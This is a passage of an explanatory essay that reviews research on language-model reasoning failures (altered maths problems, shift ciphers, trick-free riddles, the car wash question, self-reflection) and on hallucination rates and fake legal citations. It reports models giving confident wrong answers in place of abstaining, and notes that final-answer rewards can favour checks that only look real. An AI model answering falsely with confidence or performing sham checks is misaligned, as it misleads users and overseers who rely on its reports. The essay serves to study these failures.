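In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a sum solves it every time, not 80% of the time, whatever the name of the person buying the apples, so any variation at all would be a bad sign. This is a reasonable ideal, but people don't quite meet it either. The researchers grant this but believe that human variation on such problems is extremely small, which they could have tested by giving the same questions to a school class.

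The effect of adding an irrelevant clause is much harder to dismiss. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, many times more than chance could explain, and o1-preview's fell by 15. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause often didn't help, although some weaker models improved considerably.

Some of the clauses are arguably unfair. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader who assumes that people mention things for a reason might well leave out the donated items. School problems rarely contain a number that pupils aren't meant to use, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training on such problems taught the models to turn every statement into an operation. But this doesn't excuse every error. When asked what Liam should pay *now* for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower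 last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggest that more training data will not fix the problem, but their direct evidence is weak. They fine-tuned one small model, Phi-3.5, on problems with one extra condition, and it got slightly better at those and worse at problems with two. That experiment didn't involve irrelevant clauses. In their other results, larger and newer models generally handled such clauses better, as would be expected if the problem were a scaling shortfall or an incentive shortfall.

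### Why a likely answer can beat the right one

A model can solve a problem with one set of numbers and fail it with another. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain this kind of behaviour by the way LLMs are trained, which is to predict the next word (autoregression). They argue that this training should make LLMs do better in situations that are probable in internet text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They distinguish the probability of the task, the correct output and the input, and they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

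"Embers of Autoregression" uses the shift cipher as its running example. This cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and the reader decodes it by counting 13 places back. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable.

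The size of the shift matters too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
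|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Correct output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Correct output | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

Bayes' rule helps explain this effect. Let x be the coded message and y a possible decoding. The probability of y given x is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y), where p(x | y) measures how well y fits the message and p(y) is how common y is as a piece of text. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, p(x | y) is zero for every wrong decoding, so p(y) makes no difference. But suppose a model has learned the cipher only roughly. For the correct but strange sentence, p(x | y) might be ten times higher than for a wrong but ordinary one, while p(y) is a thousand times lower. The wrong sentence is then 100 times more probable.

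Altered puzzles create the same conflict. A bat-and-ball problem with a few words missing is almost identical to text found all over the internet, usually followed by "5 cents". To answer correctly, the model has to give the small difference in the question enough weight to override its very strong prediction of the usual answer. This account applies whether the model recalls an answer or follows a learned rule, since in both cases it produces a common continuation instead of one that fits the altered question. It also predicts that errors will become rarer as a model gets better at the task and persist longest where the task is still difficult for it.

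McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to do badly, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about ordinary use. They also set aside the effects of post-training. People find it easier to read a likely sentence than a random string of words, so human decoders might show some of the same gap.

In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested their account on o1-preview, a reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the shift-cipher messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Its accuracy on the least probable messages was close to GPT-4's on probable ones, but the gap between probable and improbable messages was about as wide as it had been for GPT-4.

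o1-preview had much less trouble with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. A harder sorting test, meant to check whether the tests had become too easy, used lists in which every word began with the letter i. o1-preview did noticeably better at sorting these into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote far longer hidden chains of thought for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, even where its accuracy was equal.

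McCoy and colleagues suggest adding a component that doesn't rely on probability, such as a module that runs Python code. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, whether or not the message makes sense. This failure would then count as a missing component under the definitions used for the four diagnoses, even if the network itself stayed biased toward likely text.

### Riddles without a trick

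These experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but people still cite them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post written in frustration at this, notes that the Apple paper is still often cited and that the post's author had seen no follow-up explicitly showing that newer models had overcome the failures it reported.

Later tests of altered mathematics problems suggest that the gap between strong and weak models has widened. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) took problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, changed their presentation in 14 ways, and tested eight models on the altered versions. The frontier models held up well, while open-weight models had average performance drops of up to 55%.

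Riddles test more directly whether a famous answer gets in the way. Ecosyste.ms' *Misguided Attention* (2025) collects slight variations on well-known riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling the lever would send it towards one living person. A model that gives the usual argument about saving five lives has missed the change.

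Measuring the effect of altering a puzzle requires testing the original too. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 matched pairs. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is the day after Sunday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times. The researchers also gave 100 people six of the questions each, on paper, on the Princeton campus.

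| | Genuine riddles, correct | Trick removed, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models and the people scored about the same overall, 68% and 66%, but their mistakes went in opposite directions. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, which had the trick removed. In 91% of their errors on those riddles, they used a clever interpretation where a literal one would do.

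Fascendini and colleagues then checked whether memory was responsible. They gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that remembered more riddles also solved more of them. The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). This is the best evidence here for contamination, because a general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores.

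The check relies on what the models could recite to infer what they had seen. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, controlled what models had seen by training small open models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 invented facts. One fact was that film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake. The models could complete 76% to 87% of the training sentences exactly, but when asked to fill in the director's or producer's name, they were right only 10% to 24% of the time. Practice on some of the questions raised this to 16% to 31%.

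So a model can reproduce a sentence from memory and still be unable to use the information in it. The training method may account for part of this. Ma and colleagues split each sentence at the first verb and trained the models to produce the second part from the first. "Paxton" came before the verb, so the models were trained with his name as input but not as output. Scores also tended to rise with model size, and even the largest of these models was small.

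The riddle experiment also has weaknesses. Some altered riddles, such as the one asking what is *not* full of holes and can still hold water, have no single obvious answer. Others end with "How is that possible?", which invites the reader to look for something puzzling. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but they decided to accept some clever answers to the altered versions after finding that they were valid. The pattern held under both ways of scoring. The human participants saw the same leading questions and mostly answered literally.

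The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, which removed only 8 of 600, so nearly all the riddles were apparently new to the people who answered them. Most of the riddles had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Someone who has told the joke about the horse called Sunday for years might also give the old answer to the new question. A better comparison would use people who know the originals well. The experiment shows that familiarity misleads models, but it doesn't show whether familiarity would mislead people less.

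Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the rest, answering 91% of riddles correctly across both kinds. Even if it solved every genuine riddle, that average means it solved about 82% of the altered ones, which is at least as good as the human score. Every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles. Since Gemini 3.1 Pro is also an LLM, the failure can't be inherent to LLMs, although the study doesn't show whether size, training data or post-training made the difference. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without their thinking modes and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the other eight may have failed only because they had to answer quickly.

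## Does longer reasoning remove the errors?

Unlike the models in the riddle experiment, a reasoning model can write pages of working before it answers, often with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". If models fall for lures because they answer too quickly, this working should remove most of the errors.

### How a model learns to reason at length

Developers usually train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding tasks. The model attempts each problem several times, writing a different chain of thought each time, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the chains that led to correct final answers more probable.

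One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. An attempt with reward r scores (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of everything in the right attempts and lowers it for everything in the wrong ones.

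Written steps can help because the model can refer back to them as it works. If it writes "10 cents" in its working, it can still check that figure against the stated price difference before it gives its final answer.

But in this kind of training the reward depends only on the final answer, so a sentence that merely looks like a check gets the same reward as a real check if the answer is right. Competition problems also tend to state all the relevant information, so a model could become very good at long calculations without learning to tell whether a question needs one.

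### SimpleBench

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents a test of everyday reasoning, including trick questions, about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%, and nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%.

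On SimpleBench's leaderboard from November 2025, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely better than guessing. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 41.7%, which looks like a large gain from reasoning until one notices that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, scored 41.4%. Closely related models make a better comparison:

| Models | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 18.9% | 30.9% |
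| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 44.9% | 46.4% |

Only the Claude row compares a model with itself. In the other three rows, which show gains of 12 or 13 points, the reasoning version also had further training. OpenAI's o1 scored 36.7% at medium reasoning effort, and the same model scored 40.1% at high effort. So extra time alone added little in these two cases, and most of the improvement elsewhere may have come from training. The Claude comparison understates the value of written steps, though, because the standard prompt tells models to think step by step, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably still wrote some working with thinking off.

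Scores have since risen substantially. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% by November 2025. Doroshenko's newsletter from June 2026 lists Claude Fable at 81.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports a leaderboard dated 8 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average. Tabbit, a browser company, marks these figures as unverified, so they are weaker evidence than the June scores.

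The human score on this test comes from only nine people, so it is unclear whether models have passed it. Tabbit reports 25 questions per person, or 225 answers in all. Even if everyone were equally good at such questions, the standard error would be √(0.837 × 0.163/225), or about 2.5 points. The human score could easily be 5 points higher or lower, a range that includes both 81.9% and 86.6%. The best models are now roughly level with these nine people, which makes the claim in the benchmark's title hard to defend.

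### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a much simpler question spread on social media. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

The car wash question is much like a CRT problem. The short distance suggests walking, but anyone who pictures arriving without the car will see the mistake. The question was also new, so the first models tested on it could not have memorised the solution.

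In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, requiring it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Five models correctly chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 chose it at least once, and 33 never did. Wunderlich works for Opper, which sells access to AI models and tools for supplying them with context.

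The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Seven models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. More than a quarter of the people apparently misjudged a question that critics of LLMs had treated as trivial, although some may have answered without reading it properly.

Wunderlich's results include three pairs of related models that help to show what reasoning adds:

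| Ordinary version | Correct | Reasoning version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | 0 of 10 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0 of 10 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 of 10 |
| Sonar Pro | 4 of 10 | Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0 of 10 |

Grok 4.1 gives the strongest evidence in the test that reasoning helps. Kimi improved only slightly, and Sonar got worse. But Sonar Pro had been choosing "drive" for a bad reason, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model that doesn't reason at length, was right in all ten runs, while the much larger reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in only four. Ten runs per model is a small sample, and Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which don't always turn reasoning on.

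Some of the written reasons came very close to stating that the car has to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

More recent data is limited. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models including GPT-5.4 Mini, reports that 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. It didn't repeat any trials, so it can't show how reliable those answers are.

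### Is "drive" the right answer for the right reason?

Li and colleagues point out that a model may choose driving because it is biased toward that answer, not because it understands the question. To test this, they change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, for which the person should walk. A model that understands the original question should switch its answer, while a model with a fixed bias will still choose driving.

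The first test measured how seven open-weight models respond before writing any reasoning. For each distance d, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, it used the score s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model favours walking. If a model treated the need to bring the car as decisive, s(d) would be negative at every distance. Instead, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for a trip to a coffee shop, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven models, this shift towards driving was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they favoured walking up to a distance somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

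The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance because its preference for walking was unusually weak to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it scored only +0.9 in favour of walking. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, which gives −1.6. In Wunderlich's test, where it also wrote out a reason, it chose driving only once in ten runs. Writing out a reason therefore didn't ensure the right answer, though the tests differed in wording and set-up, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning made the model worse.

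Li and colleagues then built 100 pairs of everyday questions and gave them to ten models at their default reasoning settings. In one pair, an edit replaces a couch too heavy to carry with a lamp, which reverses the sensible choice. They define selectivity as S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is how often a model takes the more demanding option when the hidden constraint applies, and p_R is how often it takes that option after the edit removes the constraint. A perfect model scores 1, while one that always takes the demanding option scores 0, even though it gets every question of the car-wash type right.

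| | Demanding option, constraint applies | Demanding option, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, and the human score is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. Still, the top models are close to it. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, and all its mistakes came from applying constraints that weren't there. One would expect the opposite from a model that takes the first easy answer. Models made a similar mistake on the altered riddles, where they looked for a trick that the researchers had removed.

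Questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest kind. In a broader set of 500 prompts without strict pairs, 14 models averaged 61.5% on these questions, compared with 82% to 93% on other kinds of hidden constraint. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.8%.

### What the model writes first

What a model writes while reasoning can matter more than how much it writes. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, it never chose driving. When told to write out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it chose driving 85% of the time. Supplying facts about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the rate only to 30%. Jo argues that the structure makes the model write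 down its goal before it reaches a conclusion. A model that has just written that the task is to get a car washed has that fact in its input when it chooses.

This fix worked much less well inside longer prompts. In the follow-up study *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same four-part structure gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none out of 20 and 6 out of 20 inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in real products. With the prompt that gave 6 correct answers, seven responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but five of them did not go on to recommend driving. That is a large share, though the text-matching program that scored the responses may have misread a few.

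Jo tested a single question, so his result can't show whether the structure improves judgement or only makes the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues checked for this with three prompts on four models. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on their broader set by 9 points, but the model's selectivity on the paired questions fell slightly, by 0.04. Only one of their twelve comparisons showed a real improvement.

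Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it in a much larger set of questions. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that make each one look like a calculation problem. A response passed only if it identified the impossibility and didn't carry out the task. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. DeepSeek R1 passed 23.8%, and in 59.7% of its responses it did the whole calculation without objecting.

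The Chinese model GLM-5.1 passed 27.1% of the questions. It failed to identify the impossibility in 28.6%, and in 44.0% it identified the impossibility but complied anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models could often supply it, so in many of these errors the model failed to use knowledge it had.

These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tested candidate questions on a strong reasoning model and kept the ones it got wrong, so they selected for failures of reasoning models in particular. A model could also score 100% by objecting to every question, as with Hagendorff and colleagues' semantic illusions. Wu and colleagues report that a short prompt closes much of the gap, but without paired questions it's impossible to know whether the prompt made the models better at noticing problems or just more likely to object.

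### What happens when a model checks its own work?

Reasoning models often go back over an answer after reaching it, which looks like the checking that CRT problems call for. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined these passages by dividing reasoning traces, mainly from mathematics problems, into 277,534 steps and labelling each with one or more of 17 categories. Four categories are kinds of reflection: checking the work so far, considering what would have happened under different conditions, finding the cause of a mistake, and changing strategy.

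Most of the checks after an answer were of the first kind, and they rarely led to a substantial revision. Chen and colleagues call these checks largely superficial, which seems a little harsh, since a check on a correct answer shouldn't change it. But when they prompted the model to reflect more fully on 62 cases in which self-correction had failed, it corrected 43 of them (69%). Some of those might have been corrected on any further attempt, though the rate is high for problems that the model had already failed to correct.

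People labelled only 9,841 of the steps, and an LLM labelled the rest. The LLM's labels agreed well with the human experts' labels overall (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81) but less well on rare categories, such as finding the cause of a mistake and considering alternatives. The finding that most checks are shallow is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how often deeper checks occur.

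A model that reviews its own answers may not become more accurate, because it can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, a the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which exceeds p only if (1 − p)a is greater than pb. For a model that is right 90% of the time at first, a must be more than nine times b. Improvement is much easier with an outside signal that marks which answers are wrong, such as a failed software test, because the model can leave its right answers alone.

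In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) summarise earlier surveys and experiments as showing that many of the gains credited to reflection depend on such outside signals, with limited success when the signals are weak. In their own experiment, eight models had to supply new CRT problems rather than answer them. A valid problem needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right answer, and it couldn't copy or lightly rework a published CRT problem. In half the sessions the models invented problems from scratch, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions from outside the CRT.

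Each session began with four problems. Three LLM judges marked them, using a list of known CRT problems for comparison, and a problem failed if any judge objected to it. The model then had to explain what had gone wrong and write itself advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. Finally, it replaced the failed problems four times, once with each form of advice and once with none.

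At first, only 59 of 256 problems (23%) were valid. After reflection, the average rose to 44%. The score could not have fallen, because the models replaced only the failed problems and kept the valid ones, so b in the calculation above was zero by design. The rise also means that a second attempt repaired about 27% of the failures, only slightly more than the 23% success rate of a first attempt. The version with no advice did about as well as two of the three versions with advice. A model that simply tried again, without learning from its mistake, would produce nearly the same figures.

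When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. In one case, o4-mini reasoned that the lily-pad problem was not part of the CRT, submitted it, and submitted it again after reflecting. Most failures were of a few common types, however, and Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that random draws from the same mix of failures would match 75% of the time. So the models do tend to repeat a particular error, but this accounts for about 11 points of the 85%, and the rest reflects how similar all the failures were.

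Reasoning models didn't benefit more from reflection than the others. In the paper's scores for individual models, the five reasoning models and the other three both gained an average of 22 points, and in one of its statistical tests the reasoning models came out slightly behind. With eight sessions per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between models. The LLM judges agreed only moderately with human markers (kappa of 0.54), and three of the eight models under test also served as judges. Nobody tested people on the task, so it isn't clear that 23% is a poor score for inventing four original trick questions. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

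### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

Reasoning may also work only up to a certain length. Weatherhead and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that keep the same rules as they grow. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. One would expect even a fairly reliable system to collapse as disks are added. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will solve the puzzle 99% of the time with three disks, about 36% of the time with ten and almost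 never with fifteen. People writing out a thousand moves by hand would also make mistakes.

Critics of the paper objected that very long solutions can exceed the limit on how much a model can write, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Both objections have merit. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, so failing to solve it isn't evidence about reasoning. The output limit explains less, because the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only 255 moves, which fit easily into a long answer. A failure at that size would need another explanation.

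The puzzles are a poor guide to the car wash problem because they are hard for nearly opposite reasons. In the Tower of Hanoi, every rule is given and the solution is a long, exact sequence of moves, which a short computer program can produce for any number of disks. The car wash question takes one step, and the hard part is realising that the step is needed.

### Is time to reason the missing component?

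If earlier models lacked only time to reason, turning reasoning on should alone remove most of these errors. Grok 4.1 came close to that on the car wash question, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not on SimpleBench, and DeepSeek R1 still failed many questions of the car-wash type even though it reasoned every time. A model can spend the extra time on irrelevant considerations, such as comparing fuel costs.

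Jo's experiment suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed to write down the goal before choosing. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 85% when it was told to do so, with the same parameters, so it lacked neither size nor knowledge for this question. But that instruction came from someone who already knew where the trap was, and the instruction stopped working reliably inside a longer prompt. It is also not much use to people who ask for advice because they haven't spotted the trap, since they wouldn't know to add it.

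Training could make models take this step unprompted, in which case the failure would be at least partly due to insufficient incentive. The SimpleBench pairs are consistent with that, since the larger gains came where developers had changed the training as well as the reasoning time. For problems that a program can check, such as the Tower of Hanoi, adding the program is a more direct remedy than changing the training or the reasoning time.

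Weatherhead and colleagues doubt that longer reasoning will fix the problem, and think that reliable performance will need outside checks until models can monitor themselves. Their evidence supports this for the models of 2025. It supports a structural gap much more weakly, because several later systems of the same basic kind now answer the car wash question correctly every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matches human raters on paired questions where a fixed preference lowers the score. No one has yet tested one current model on such pairs with its reasoning turned off and then on.

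## How often do models hallucinate, and does the rate fall as they grow?

Court decisions are the clearest public record of harm from hallucination. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT and submitted nonexistent case law to a federal court in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions kept by the law lecturer Damien Charlotin, dates this one to 22 June 2023. By late December 2025, the database held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 1,545 cases as of 4 June 2026. The latest count, which the technology vendor Vaquill took from Charlotin's database, is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

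From December to October, the database grew by about five cases a day, nearly three times the pace of 2025, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. The growth doesn't show whether models hallucinate more or less often, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. If that number tripled while the error rate halved, the count would still go up. The database also misses every fake citation that no judge noticed. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin as saying that he tracks decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated content, a narrower category than fake citations or AI use in general.

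A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on which questions it is asked and how its answers are marked.

### Why published rates run from 1% to over 80%

GPT-5 and its close relatives have had hallucination rates of about 1%, 72% and 81%, all without web search:

| Test | What the model does | Rate | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Writes long answers on well-documented topics | About 1% | Individual claims |
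| HalluHard | Answers specialist questions and cites sources | 72% | Individual claims, or whole answers for code |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers hard factual questions from memory | 81% | Responses that were not correct |

Much of the gap between the first two comes from the difficulty of the questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built the test in *HalluHard* because models were scoring near the maximum on older tests, which ask about things that the web covers thoroughly. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising a text, replaced its test set for the same reason, after the top models had reached similar scores. The tests in use at any time therefore tend to be ones that current models fail, and headline rates may not fall from year to year even if models improve, because the questions have become harder.

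Access to search also matters. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores from a set of tests by Google:

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The best and worst of these models are 46 points apart when they answer from memory and 11 points apart when they can search. The two columns come from different tasks, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to what search adds. Both columns measure accuracy, which doesn't give the hallucination rate directly. Claude's 30.6% doesn't mean it answered the other 69.4% of questions falsely, since it may have declined to answer many of them. Hacks/Hackers overlooks this when it takes Gemini's overall score of 68.8% to mean that the model gets facts wrong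 about a third of the time.

### What does an 86% hallucination rate mean?

The third cause of disagreement is the denominator, and the test introduced in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has an unusual one. The company, which compares AI models, generated the test's 6,000 questions automatically from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software.

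Let c be the share of questions a model answers correctly and w the share it answers wrongly. On the rest, it abstains or gives a partial answer. The hallucination rate is w/(1 − c), or wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. The net score is 100 × (c − w), so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, and an abstention leaves it unchanged.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives 20, which matches its net score on the April 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

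The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for its two main rivals at the time. The last column leaves out abstentions and partial answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 | 29% |
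| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 | 30% |

Claude does much better than Gemini on Artificial Analysis's measure. But when the two models commit to an answer, they are almost equally reliable.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. That makes it relevant to structural claims, which have to be about abstention, but it is a poor measure of how often a user will read something false. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Other models of that size answer only a few percent of the questions correctly, so it almost certainly achieved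 that rate by declining nearly all of them.

### Three reports that scale made things worse

The idea that bigger models might be less truthful goes back at least to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions invite false answers based on common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 17 percentage points below a model from the same family with 125 million.

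Lin and colleagues attributed this to the training text. If many people write that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts text better will be more likely to repeat the mistake. Uninformative answers also raised the smallest models' scores, because they count as truthful. Similarly, in the early CRT results, a model had to understand the question before it could fall for the lure.

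TruthfulQA chose most of its questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping most of the ones it answered correctly, which would make that model look worse than the smaller ones. But larger models also did worse on 380 questions written without this filter. The trend did not continue in later models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA and that post-training then brought a large improvement. This makes the problem look more like a result of what training rewarded than of a lack of size.

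In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and sorted the responses into correct, wrong and avoidant. Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. Wrong answers rose as a share of the responses that weren't correct. This share is nearly the same quantity as the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, and it can rise while a model is getting more questions right.

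The models tested differed in both size and post-training, so the paper's title combines two causes. An early base model also "avoids" a question by rambling or changing the subject, which hardly shows that it recognises the limits of its knowledge. Losing that kind of avoidance matters mainly because a reader is more likely to notice rambling than a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's own figures for its reasoning models drew more public attention. PersonQA is a test that OpenAI uses internally, with questions about public figures. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gives these results:

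| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

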